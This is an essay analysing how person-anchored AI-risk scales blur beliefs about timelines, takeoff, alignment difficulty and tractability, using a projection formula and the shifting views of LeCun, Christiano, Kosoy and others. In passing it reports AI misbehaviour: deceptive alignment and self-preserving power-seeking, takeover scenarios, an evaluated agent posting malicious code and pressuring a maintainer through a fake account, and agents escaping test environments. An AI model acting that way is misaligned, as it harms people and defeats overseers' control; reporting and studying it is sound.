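# How person-anchored risk scales blur distinct beliefs about AI danger

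## What these scales ask, and the beliefs they combine

On a person-anchored scale, people place their own view between those of two or more named people. In conversations about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), the named people are often Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who rejects the idea that AI threatens humanity, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Suppose a dinner guest places himself "about two-thirds of the way to Yudkowsky." The person who asked may conclude that the guest thinks a catastrophe is quite likely, expects powerful AI soon, doubts that its makers can control it and would probably support slowing it down, though the guest has said none of this. Such an answer combines at least four beliefs: when powerful AI will arrive, how fast it will then improve, how hard it is to make safe, and how much difference effort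 can make.

The question is a conversational habit, not an established survey instrument. It has no standard wording, and the anchors (the people who mark points on the scale) vary by asker. It most resembles asking for someone's p(doom), their stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. That term began as shorthand among users of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, and spread more widely in 2023, though speakers still differ on what counts as doom and by when. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, calls it "suddenly mainstream" and describes swapping estimates as a ritual. According to Dahlgren, in *The spectrum of views on AI safety*, someone who asks for a p(doom) at a cocktail party usually just wants to hear a general take. Asking about LeCun and Yudkowsky gets that general take without requiring a percentage, which is probably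 much of the question's appeal.

### The people who serve as anchors

Yudkowsky is the usual high anchor on these scales. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) lists his p(doom) as above 95%.

LeCun, a professor at New York University and for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, is usually the low anchor. Fortune (2023) reported that at a press event in Paris he called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous". He also said there that he had no doubt machines would eventually outsmart people, but thought this was many years away. He trusted experts to keep AI safe, and said that if a system turned out to be unsafe, "you just don't build it."

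LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks, and journalists call the three the "godfathers of AI". That shared standing helps explain why LeCun is such a convenient anchor. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* introduces him as the only one of the three who does not acknowledge the risks of advanced AI. Hinton, who also won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, left Google in 2023 and has warned about AI since. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives his estimate of the chance of extinction as 10–20%. Bengio founded the Mila research institute in Montreal and endorsed a pause on the most advanced AI research in 2023. On his website, he breaks the risk of catastrophe into several conditional probabilities and invites readers to fill in their own.

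Paul Christiano is often the middle person on these scales. He ran the team at OpenAI that worked on aligning language models, and had moved to the Alignment Research Center, a research group, by the time Filan (2021) interviewed him for a podcast. The summary of AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview from August 2019, shows that he fell in the middle because he thought the risk was large but was more optimistic than the researchers at MIRI. His position means only that he stood between two other people, and he has since sounded more alarmed. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon.

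### Lines, charts and camps

The plainest written example is a question on LessWrong. A user wondered whether temperament explains opinions about AI, and asked readers to report their concern about AI risk (high, medium or low) and their tolerance for risk in everyday life. The user gave Yudkowsky as an example of high concern, Christiano of medium and LeCun of low. Only the user answered the question. Other writers on the forum choose other anchors. Vanessa Kosoy's *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, for example, uses Christiano as one of its two poles.

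Some websites place people's views along a drawn line. Improve the News' *Does AI Pose an Existential Threat to Humanity?* has a bar that runs from LOW to HIGH and a quotation for each of about twenty figures, including the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who died in 1964. The quotations are not all about the size of the threat. Bengio said in June 2023 that current AI is "not anywhere close" to an existential threat but that future AI could become one. That is a statement about timing, so it has no obvious place on the bar. Doom or Bloom, a site that invites visitors to "discover where you land", arranges more than forty public figures between those two words, with Yudkowsky first and the investor Marc Andreessen near the other end. It puts two pessimists who expect nearly opposite futures next to each other. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who expects AI to surpass people at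 nearly everything within years, is third. Ed Zitron, a writer best known for arguing that the AI industry is a bubble, is fourth, just ahead of Hinton.

The AI Compass is a quiz that uses 29 questions to sort people into 30 types, according to Willison's *The AI Compass* (2026). FlowingData describes the two axes of its chart, one from overhyped to transformative and the other from bad to good. But the result also names a person, because each type has a "patron saint", as disassociated's *Use the AI compass to chart your AI archetype* (2026) explains. Willison, a programmer, was matched with himself. The disassociated writer was matched with Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, and had doubts about the accompanying label, "The True Believer".

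Readers can place themselves in the same way on lists of p(doom) values, which attach numbers to the names. Shendruk's table is headed "Everyone who's anyone has a p(doom)" and runs from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, at "more than 0%" to Yudkowsky. The campaign group PauseAI opens its *List of p(doom) values* with LeCun, whose entry reads "less likely than an asteroid", and cautions that people use different definitions and often leave out the time horizon. A reader can still choose the name that feels right from either list.

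Camp labels sort people into groups instead of placing them along a line. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) lists prominent people on two sides, with Dario Amodei of Anthropic warning that AI could wipe out humanity and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia calling this nonsense. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, has complained that people keep asking him whether he is "a boomer or a doomer". He proposes instead dividing people who worry about AI safety into those who want their own company or country to reach superintelligence first, and safely, and those who don't want anyone to race. As a test, he points to a 2025 statement against building superintelligence. He offered it to the chief executives of the leading American AI companies, and none of them signed, though several had signed a 2023 statement that AI could cause extinction. Tegmark's camps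 therefore sort people by what they would do, and a very worried person can belong to either.

Writers who prefer three camps disagree on which three. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) puts Hinton and Bengio in a faction of "A.I. safety people". *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public* divides people into doomers, realists and boosters, and places Yudkowsky, Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell among the doomers. Its boosters include LeCun and Emad Mostaque, co-founder of Stability AI, who in 2024 gave a p(doom) of 50%. In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2026) name their groups after predictions that whoever builds advanced AI first will dominate everyone else, that humanity will lose control of it and die out or be permanently disempowered, or that AI will take over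 many human tasks without remaking civilisation. They concede that many experts hedge across all three.

*Three camps in AI x-risk discussions* is the most informative of these schemes because it gives reasons as well as names. Its doomers, such as Yudkowsky, often put p(doom) above 95%. Its worriers, the middle camp, give estimates from below 0.1% to above 90%, which is nearly the whole range of possible answers. Its dismissers think the risk should play no part in policy, for at least four different reasons. They may believe that dangerous AI is very far off, that the transition to it will be slow enough for society to adjust, that control will be easy, or that the proposed remedies are worse than the problem. The first three reasons correspond to beliefs about timelines, takeoff speed and alignment difficulty. The fourth concerns tractability, but also the remedies' downsides.

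### The four beliefs

Timelines are beliefs about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) or a similar level of AI will arrive. AGI here means AI that can do most of the intellectual or economic work that humans do. Dahlgren would instead ask for the year of "transformative AI", which brings a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A person could reasonably give a different date for that than for AGI, so the exact threshold matters. Timelines determine, for example, whether to fund slow research. A programme that trains doctoral students may need five years to produce its first independent researchers. That is a good investment for someone who expects AGI in twenty years, but someone who expects it in three would do better to seek an early pause or pay for safeguards that already exist.

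A person can expect advanced AI soon without belonging at the Yudkowsky end of the scale. At a public debate in June 2023, Bengio and Tegmark defended the claim that AI research poses an existential threat, and LeCun was one of the two speakers against it. *Munk AI debate* reports that Bengio and Tegmark thought superhuman AI might come in 5–20 years, and that LeCun gave the same range for human-level AI. He disagreed with them about whether the result would be dangerous, and also about the route, since he thought language models would play no part in it.

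Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Timelines are about when that process starts, so AGI could arrive in 2060 and far surpass humans within a month, or arrive next year and take decades to do so. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano expects little time between weak and very strong systems, and says AI's share of intellectual work could go from a tiny minority to a large majority "over a few years". A commenter on *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* quotes LeCun as saying that a "hard takeoff", meaning an abrupt one, is "utterly impossible", and replies that takeoffs lasting months have a probability above 10%, depending on the definition.

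Takeoff speed determines whether a government can regulate by reacting. If takeoff lasts ten years, regulators can require companies to report incidents, study the failures and tighten the rules after each one. If it lasts two months, regulators will have to rely more or less on the rules and safeguards that exist on the first day.

Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make advanced AI reliably pursue what its makers intend. The doomers described in *Three camps* think every current technical proposal will fail, because each works only on systems that lack some essential ingredient of intelligence and will break down on the first system that has it. LeCun compares safety with an off switch and a decision not to build, which assumes nearly the opposite, that makers will notice a dangerous system and be able to act. A developer about to train a new model needs a view on this. If alignment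 is easy, ordinary training followed by careful testing is reasonable. If it is so hard that a misaligned system could pass the tests, good results are weak grounds for going ahead, and the developer should wait for better methods.

Tractability is how far the risk would fall with more research, policy or caution. A donor who wants to reduce the danger from AI needs to know how much the next million dollars would help, and the size of the danger alone is not enough to work that out. The 2019 summary by AI Impacts gives three separate reasons Christiano thought AI safety was worth working on, any of which could be true without the others: the risk was large, few people worked on safety, and the work could succeed.

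### Why a hard problem can be tractable

Alignment difficulty and tractability are easy to confuse, since "hard" in everyday speech suggests that trying is pointless. To distinguish them, let *R*(*e*) be the risk of catastrophe when the world puts effort *e* into reducing it. Alignment difficulty helps determine how large *e* must be before *R*(*e*) becomes small. Tractability is how much *R* falls when *e* rises slightly from its present level.

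Extra research can reduce risk more when alignment is hard than when it is easy, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose alignment is very hard and the risk is 40%, but doubling the research would lower it to 30%. The problem would remain mostly unsolved, yet the extra research would remove ten percentage points of risk, which few other uses of the money could match. Now suppose alignment is easy and companies have already done most of what it requires, so the risk is 2% and doubling the research would lower it to 1.9%. The extra research would then remove only a tenth of a percentage point.

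An easy problem can also stay unsolved because nobody works on it. Christiano does not think alignment is easy, but he gives a reason to expect some neglect: companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving it, so commercial pressure will not force them to solve it until it is too late. If the missing work turned out to be cheap, a modest amount of money or a simple legal requirement would greatly lower the risk.

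Effort can also take forms other than research. The doomers described in *Three camps* think that alignment is beyond anyone's present ability and that more money for current methods would achieve almost nothing, but that a ban on advanced AI research would prevent the disaster if it held. Whether they count as hopeless about tractability depends on which kind of effort the question is about, and on whether they think governments could ever agree on such a ban.

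Published charts sometimes merge the two beliefs in a single label. *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, which accompanies a book on extinction risk by William Leiss and Richard Smith, sorts public figures into four groups. The mildest is "tractable", meaning external control of AI is enough; the next is "solvable with effort"; the most severe is "alignment unsolvable". Someone who thinks nobody will ever align a superintelligence, but that strict outside controls could keep anyone from building one, fits both "tractable" and "alignment unsolvable".

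## How one position on a line hides several beliefs

To answer "about two-thirds of the way to Yudkowsky", the dinner guest had to turn several beliefs into one number. People probably do this by feel, but a simple geometric model shows how the beliefs would combine if they did it carefully. Each belief gets a score, so a person's outlook is a point in a space with one dimension for each belief. The two anchors are also points in that space, and the scale is the straight line through them. The respondent's answer is the spot on that line nearest to their own point, which mathematicians call the point's projection onto the line.

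### The formula and an example

The position is

*s* = Σ *w*(*x* − *a*)(*b* − *a*) / Σ *w*(*b* − *a*)²

Here *s* is the respondent's position, which is 0 at the low anchor and 1 at the high anchor. For each belief, *x* is the respondent's score, *a* is the low anchor's and *b* is the high anchor's. The weight *w* is how much that belief matters to the respondent when they compare outlooks. Σ means adding up the results for all the beliefs. The top half multiplies the respondent's distance from the low anchor by the gap between the anchors. The bottom half is what the top half would equal for someone who agreed with the high anchor about everything, so that person's *s* is 1.

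A respondent who asks which anchor they disagree with less is using the same model. If they measure disagreement as the weighted sum of squared differences, their *s* is above one half exactly when they disagree less with the high anchor than with the low one.

In this invented example, Nora and Karim score four beliefs from 0 to 10. The low anchor scores 0 on all four, and the high anchor scores 10 on all four.

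| Belief | 0 means | 10 means | Nora | Karim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | AGI is far off | AGI comes soon | 9 | 2 |
| Takeoff speed | gradual | sudden | 2 | 8 |
| Alignment difficulty | easy to align | hard to align | 3 | 7 |
| Tractability | effort helps a lot | the risk is hard to influence | 6 | 3 |

If all four beliefs have equal weight, the formula's numerator is 200 and its denominator is 400 for both people. Each gets *s* = 0.5, or 5 on a line from 0 to 10. With anchors at the ends of every scale, the formula is an average of the scores.

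Nora and Karim would want quite different things done, although a minister who heard "5" from both of them would think they agreed. Nora expects AGI almost immediately, but she thinks it will improve slowly and be fairly easy to control, and she doubts that extra effort would change much. She would ask for cheap safeguards this year that officials can correct as they go, such as tests before release and compulsory incident reports. Karim thinks AGI is decades away but will then quickly surpass human ability and be hard to control. He also thinks preparation works, so he would pay for a long research programme and want governments to agree on binding limits well before anyone needs them.

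If both decide that timelines matter twice as much as each of the other beliefs, Nora moves to (2 × 9 + 2 + 3 + 6) / 5 = 5.8, and Karim moves to (2 × 2 + 8 + 7 + 3) / 5 = 4.4. Neither has changed their mind about AI. With other weights, Nora could defend any position between her lowest score, 2, and her highest, 9. So when two people give different positions, a listener can't tell whether they hold different beliefs or weigh the same beliefs differently.

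### Same position, different beliefs

Two people with the same weights get the same position whenever their differences cancel out. Nora is 7 points above Karim on timelines and 3 above on tractability, but 6 below on takeoff speed and 4 below on alignment difficulty.

Such cancelling is common. If people give whole-number scores, there are 14,641 sets of answers to the four questions, and equal weights reduce them to 41 positions. Of those sets, 891 land on 5, while only one lands on each of 0 and 10. A listener can therefore infer a lot from an answer at either end but very little from one in the middle. Someone with scores of 10, 10, 0 and 0 shares the midpoint with someone who has 0, 0, 10 and 10, though in this space they are as far apart as the two anchors.

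Richard Ngo's *Five clusters of alignment researchers* divides AI safety researchers into groups that he thinks of as roughly equal in size. The MIRI cluster, centred on Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a very high p(doom). Its reasons include instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would benefit from gaining power and staying switched on, and deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training while pursuing some other aim. Members of the structural risk cluster, including Dan Hendrycks, David Krueger and Andrew Critch, also think doom is more likely than not, "but not for the same reasons". They focus on interactions among many AI systems and on pressures outside the training process that favour some systems over others.

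On a scale of overall worry, these two clusters would be close together. But a reliable way to make every AI do what its owner intends would remove most of the MIRI cluster's grounds for alarm and leave much of the structural cluster's, because obedient AIs with rival owners would still compete. In June 2023, Tegmark described one such future to The Hub, a Canadian publication, in which companies that keep human workers lose to companies that replace them. The same then happens with human chief executives, generals and governments, until people are no longer needed or in control.

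The other three clusters are even harder to put in order. The Constellation cluster, named after a shared office, includes Christiano and is more optimistic than the first two. The prosaic cluster, which includes Dario Amodei, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, prefers experiments on existing kinds of AI to conceptual arguments. Ngo singles it out for short timelines, so the group best known for expecting AGI soon does not have the highest p(doom). The mainstream cluster typically worries more about misuse than about misaligned AI. Easy alignment would not ease that worry much, because an AI that reliably obeys its owner will also obey a malicious one. Ngo calls any division of this kind "inherently very lossy", and placing people on a single line loses more information than sorting them into five clusters.

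A person's position on the scale also doesn't show what they want governments to do. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who analysed a public debate in *Munk AI debate*, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within 50 years above 10%, but he was weakly against a ban that others had proposed on large training runs. He also saw no reason to combine the risk AI creates and the risk it might avert into one "yay AI versus boo AI" axis. He argued that if both risks were high, people should look for ways to make AI safer without giving it up.

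### When the anchors agree

The position *s* can also be written as a weighted average. Each belief contributes the respondent's fraction of the way from the low anchor to the high one, (*x* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*), weighted by *w*(*b* − *a*)². If the anchors are 8 points apart on alignment difficulty and 2 points apart on timelines, alignment difficulty counts sixteen times as much, even for a respondent who cares equally about both. If the anchors have the same score on a belief, it adds nothing to the top or bottom of the original formula, so the respondent could hold any view on it without moving along the line.

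This nearly happens to timelines on a scale that runs from LeCun to Bengio, if it uses their views from June 2023. That month they took opposite sides in the Munk debate on whether AI research poses an existential threat, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. Yet both LeCun and his opponents spoke of timelines of 5–20 years. Bengio even told The Hub that LeCun was among the experts who thought AI smarter than people could come in a few years.

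LeCun and Bengio disagreed mainly about how hard alignment is. LeCun told The Hub that safety was "just another engineering problem" and compared it with making turbojets reliable, which took enormous work but succeeded. He expected that machines would not want to dominate anyone, since people got that drive from evolving as a social species. Bengio thought that almost any goal would give an AI a reason to preserve itself and control its surroundings, and that it was very hard to get a machine to do what people intend.

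LeCun also had a particular design in mind, "a potential solution, which we haven't built". Byrnes thinks this design is probably the biggest reason he and LeCun disagree. LeCun believes he knows roughly how to make a human-level AI that stays subservient, while Byrnes expects the same design to produce an AI that pursues its own interests with no regard for people. LeCun's answer to the problem of malicious users is that good people will have more powerful AI than bad people. If Byrnes is right, that answer also fails, because there would be no good AI to defend anyone with.

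A scale from LeCun to Bengio would miss how Mitchell differs from LeCun. She thought that language models and LeCun's own research programme would both fail, and that AI capable of threatening humanity would not arrive in the foreseeable future. As an invented example, suppose Mitchell scores 1 on timelines and 1 on alignment difficulty, LeCun scores 7 and 1, and Bengio scores 7 and 7. If only these two scores count, and they have equal weight, Mitchell's position on the scale is exactly 0, the same as LeCun's, even though she disagrees with him about timing as much as he disagrees with Bengio about alignment.

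If Mitchell replaces LeCun as the low anchor, LeCun's position becomes 0.5, which makes him the moderate even though he agrees completely with Mitchell on one belief and completely with Bengio on the other. Something similar may have happened at the debate. In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, Karl von Wendt compared the four speakers' answers question by question and thought LeCun came across as somewhat "in the middle of the spectrum". He speculated that this drew in undecided listeners.

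Like the scale, the audience vote hid different beliefs behind one answer. Support for the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards, which organisers measured by email after the voting system broke down. Someone who voted against the motion might have believed LeCun, who said very capable AI was coming and people would control it, or Mitchell, who said such AI was not coming. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* describes the two as a mixed team of a booster and a realist.

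Even a careful listener could confuse a belief about the arrival of superhuman AI with one about its danger. Von Wendt first recorded Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe as 10–50%. Bengio replied in the comments that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

People in the debate also seem to give timelines very different weights. LeCun told The Hub that Hinton had become alarmed after cutting his estimate for human-level AI from 50 or 100 years away to perhaps 20. LeCun had a similar date in mind but was not alarmed. Bengio said in his interview that people should start work on the problem whether AI was three years away or thirty. Byrnes thought, though, that Bengio came close on stage to conceding that only AI within 20 years would justify concern. Byrnes gives the date little weight. He writes that if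 astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit Earth in 2123, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat.

Some of the apparent disagreement arose because the speakers were describing different risks. Let *R*(*e*) be the risk when the world makes effort *e*. LeCun said there was no existential risk because people would solve the problem, which is a claim about *R* at the level of effort he expected. Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that they would make the effort. Byrnes compares this with fire in cities. An outside observer can say that fires rarely spread through a city, while the fire chief, whose work keeps them from spreading, thinks constantly about the danger. Two people could agree on the whole curve *R*(*e*) and still put themselves at opposite ends of a line. Byrnes did not think this caused much of the confusion in the debate, but it may cause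 more at a dinner, where there is no moderator to ask which risk a guest means.

It is now less clear when LeCun expects advanced AI. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports a talk in which he was optimistic about human-level AI within 5–10 years, probably through designs other than today's language models. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026) reports that when asked at a summit in India whether superintelligence was near, he answered "Possibly not in mine", apparently meaning his lifetime. The two statements may be consistent, since human-level AI and superintelligence are different thresholds. But if he now expects a long gap between them, a scale from LeCun to Bengio would have to reflect takeoff speed more than it did in 2023.

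LeCun's other beliefs have changed little. In October 2026 he told an audience in Seoul that AI advances gradually in many fields, so no all-powerful system could suddenly appear and rule humanity. Park (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, also quotes him as saying that AI development with proper safety standards is safer than building jets. The same month, Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He blamed bad design and poor human oversight for recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments and hacked other systems.

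### Views outside the anchors' range

People who hear that someone is "between Christiano and Yudkowsky" will probably assume that each of the person's beliefs is somewhere between theirs. Vanessa Kosoy is a counterexample. Her review of the two men's disagreements uses them as opposite poles, calling Christiano's camp "Prosers" and Yudkowsky's "Poets", though Yudkowsky objected to his label. In her description, Poets tend to be more pessimistic than Prosers, expect a faster takeoff and put more value on theory, while Prosers tend to learn by experimenting on real systems. Kosoy counts herself as a Poet but says she disagrees with both men on some points.

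Kosoy is closer to Yudkowsky on takeoff speed. Christiano expects AI to start contributing seriously to AI research while progress is still ordinary, and to speed it up only gradually. He has modelled this growth as a hyperbola, where the rate of progress is the square of the level already reached (d*x*/d*t* = *x*²). The curve is smooth but reaches infinity at a finite date. Kosoy suggests using two of these curves, one for AI that helps with research in mundane ways, such as by being a better tool, and one for AI built to be as good as possible at improving itself. Actual progress follows whichever curve is higher. When the second overtakes the first, ability does not jump, but its growth rate may, which could bring the explosive part of the curve much closer.

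Kosoy's timelines are longer than those of either man anchoring the scale, so she falls outside its range on that belief. She thinks people have several important algorithmic properties that current AI lacks, and that each will probably take a qualitative advance to achieve. She therefore expects progress to come in spurts and to take longer. On a line whose high end means both "soon" and "sudden", this argument moves her higher for suddenness but lower for timing. She is also more optimistic than Yudkowsky, partly because of her longer timelines and partly because she has hopes for her own research.

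Some invented scores show how the formula treats a view like this. Suppose the low anchor scores 6 on timelines and 3 on takeoff speed, the high anchor scores 8 and 9, and the respondent scores 3 and 8. With equal weights, timelines contribute (3 − 6) × (8 − 6) = −6 to the numerator and takeoff speed contributes (8 − 3) × (9 − 3) = 30. The denominator is 4 + 36 = 40, so the position is 24/40, or 0.6. This is a little past the middle of the line, and a reader given only that number couldn't tell that the respondent expects AGI later than both anchors do.

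A person's view can also fall outside the scale's range. LeCun thinks a sudden takeoff is impossible and that engineers can make AI safe, so he would belong somewhere below Christiano on a line from Christiano to Yudkowsky. If the scale starts at Christiano, the lowest answer LeCun can give is 0, which is also the score of Christiano, who considers the risk large.

### When a line loses little

A defender of these scales can accept the arithmetic and reply that people are not spread evenly over the 14,641 combinations. If those who expect AGI soon usually also expect a sudden takeoff and a hard alignment problem, most people will be close to the line, and readers can infer most of what they believe from their position on it.

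There are reasons to expect some of these beliefs to go together. A sudden takeoff would make alignment harder by leaving less time to find and correct mistakes. An early AGI would leave less time for research beforehand. Kosoy thinks the dispute about takeoff speed underlies several of the other disagreements between Christiano and Yudkowsky. People also pick up sets of beliefs from those around them. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, describes groups that share core assumptions about AI, as well as annual events, funders and online forums. But he adds that views vary a good deal within each group, and that knowing someone's rough affiliation isn't enough to know their exact beliefs.

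For the line to capture 90% of the variation in the four beliefs, the correlation between each pair would have to be about 0.87. This assumes that all four beliefs vary by the same amount from person to person, that every pair has the same correlation *ρ*, that the beliefs are weighted equally, and that the anchors are at all 0s and all 10s. The share of the total variation that lies along the line is then (1 + 3*ρ*) / 4, where *ρ* is 0 for unrelated beliefs and 1 for perfectly correlated ones. Unrelated beliefs give a share of 25%, and a correlation of 0.5, which is high for survey answers about different subjects, gives 62.5%.

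LeCun, Mitchell and Kosoy are three specialists with carefully worked-out views, so their examples can't show how common their combinations of beliefs are among everyone who might answer the question in casual conversation. Finding that out requires surveys that ask many people about each belief separately.

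## What goes wrong when people are the marks on the scale

The formula for a position on the scale requires a score for each anchor on each belief. The question gives only names, so respondents fill in the scores from what they remember of an interview, a headline or a book. Two people with identical beliefs about AI will give different answers if they remember the anchors differently. An anchor may also have changed their mind, or never have held the view people attribute to them. And some respondents may place themselves further from an anchor just because they dislike that person.

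### Two pictures of LeCun

Longterm Wiki's profile of Yann LeCun lists his AGI timeline as "50+ years", with high confidence, citing a 2024 interview. In the Munk debate a year earlier, he spoke of 5–20 years. Someone who read the profile and someone who heard the debate could place the low end of the scale decades apart.

A likely explanation is the profile's added statement that human-level AI will never come "via current methods". LeCun thinks language models are a dead end, so his date depends on whether the question is about today's methods or any method. The profile puts both answers in one entry. Its fact box also lists him as chief AI scientist at Meta, although its text says he left in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, a startup working on AI that models the physical world.

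A respondent's position on the scale can depend heavily on how she pictures the anchors. Suppose only timelines and alignment difficulty count, with equal weight, and Yudkowsky scores 10 on both. A respondent scores 8 on timelines and 2 on alignment difficulty, and her position is found by projecting her scores onto the line from LeCun, at 0, to Yudkowsky, at 1. If she pictures LeCun scoring 0 on both questions, her position is 0.5. If she pictures him scoring 8 on timelines and 0 on difficulty, it is about 0.19. Watching a recording of the debate could change her picture of LeCun in this way and move her from the middle of the scale to near the bottom, without changing any of her beliefs about AI.

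### Christiano's numbers

In August 2019, Christiano told AI Impacts that alignment had about "10% doominess". When an interviewer asked what that meant, he said that failing to align AI made the future 10% worse in expectation. That average loss could come from a 10% chance of losing everything or a 20% chance of losing half. The figure covered only cases where people try to build an AI that does what they want and get one that isn't trying to, and he said it left out most of what people normally worry about. He also called the number made up and warned that a second interview would produce different numbers.

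*Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets out the separate probabilities he was giving for different outcomes by 2023. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, including 7 percentage points for a future in which the first powerful AI does not take over but builds smarter AI that eventually does. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, with almost half of that coming from causes other than takeover, such as more destructive wars. He gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in the same ten years. A reader who wanted a single p(doom) could have taken any of these.

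In November 2026, Paul Christiano said in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge on Earth, and that people who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He hoped governments would slow development, but thought the risk would remain exceptionally high even then. A few days later, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he said the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk".

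| When | Number | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 10% | average loss of the future's value from failing to align AI |
| 2023 | 22% | AI takeover, including a later one by AI's successors |
| 2023 | 20% | most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, from any cause |
| 2023 | 46% | humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI |
| November 2026 | about 50% | takeover within three years, if development continues at full speed |
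| November 2026 | about 10% | takeover within one year |

Christiano has almost certainly become more worried, but the first and last rows have the same number, so a list that recorded only percentages could show no change in seven years. The best comparison is between the 22% from 2023 and the coin flip from 2026, since both concern takeover. The 2026 figure is more than twice as large, even though its much shorter deadline should make it smaller. It also assumes full speed, which should make it larger, but that assumption probably can't account for the whole difference if the risk stays exceptionally high even with a slowdown.

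It is harder to say which of his beliefs changed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. These results are mainly evidence about timelines and takeoff speed. He told Patel there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. In 2019 he had said that his 10% would be higher if AI came soon, so shorter timelines alone may explain some of the increase.

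He may have become more pessimistic about alignment too. In 2019 he said that seeing AI systems become deceptive was one thing that would change his mind. In Toronto he described a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code, then used a fake account to pressure the software's maintainer. According to Patel, he now thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence.

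Retellings again change which event the estimate refers to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises the view as a 50% chance that "things end disastrously" if developers press ahead, and omits the three-year limit. The subtitle of Wells's article, "AI will probably kill most of us", is stronger than the passages he quotes from the first lecture. In those passages, takeover is a coin flip if development continues at full speed, and many deaths are "reasonably likely" if takeover happens. Christiano did tell the audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason most of them would die, but the most likely cause can still have a probability well below one half.

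When an anchor's belief changes, respondents' positions on the scale change too. Suppose a scale from Christiano to Yudkowsky measures only one belief, with Yudkowsky at 10 and a respondent at 7. If Christiano is at 3, the respondent is 4/7 of the way from Christiano to Yudkowsky, or about 0.57. If Christiano moves up to 6, the respondent's position falls to 1/4. Surveys taken before and after that move would show a less worried public even if only Christiano had changed his mind.

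Adding a date to the name helps if the person was speaking publicly at the time. Christiano went on to head the US government's AI Safety Institute, and a LessWrong commenter warned that he had withdrawn from public discussion during that job and that his writings were therefore well out of date with his beliefs.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Kosoy originally placed Yudkowsky on her axis from Prosers to Poets as a "typical Poet", someone who wants to solve alignment problems on paper before they appear in real systems. Yudkowsky disagreed in a comment on her review. He fits her description in that he does not believe experiments on systems weak enough to be safe will produce methods that still work on dangerous ones. But he doesn't expect solutions on paper to work either. He wants humanity to "back off and augment", which means stopping and making people more intelligent before going any further.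 Kosoy changed "typical Poet" to "sort-of Poet" and noted that he departs from her description in an important way.

His objection matters for anyone who uses the scale to decide what to support. A donor who felt close to the Yudkowsky end of Kosoy's axis might fund theoretical research that Yudkowsky himself would expect to fail. Kosoy had written a detailed review of the dispute, and she knows the field far better than most people who might answer such a question casually.

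### Liking and disliking the anchors

Someone who finds Yudkowsky arrogant may avoid his end of the scale even if they agree with most of his arguments, and someone who dislikes Meta may avoid LeCun's end. No published study seems to have measured this effect for AI figures.

Political scientists have found similar effects with politicians and political groups. *Attitude Attribution* (Brady and Sniderman, 1985) found that Americans work out where liberals and conservatives stand on issues partly from how they feel about each group. In *Polarizing Cues* (2012), Nicholson told some survey respondents that a party leader supported a policy and named no leader to others. People became less supportive of the policy when the leader was from the other party, but hardly more supportive when the leader was from their own. If AI figures have the same effect, disliked anchors will distort answers more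 than admired ones. But most people feel much more strongly about presidents than about computer scientists, so the effect may be smaller outside the circles where these AI figures are well known.

An experiment could test whether respondents' answers depend on how they feel about the people named on the scale. Researchers would give half the respondents a scale marked with two names and the other half the same scale with anonymous summaries of those two people's views, then ask everyone how they feel about the two people. If the names changed the answers mostly among respondents with strong feelings, those feelings would probably be the cause.

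### Correcting for how people use a scale

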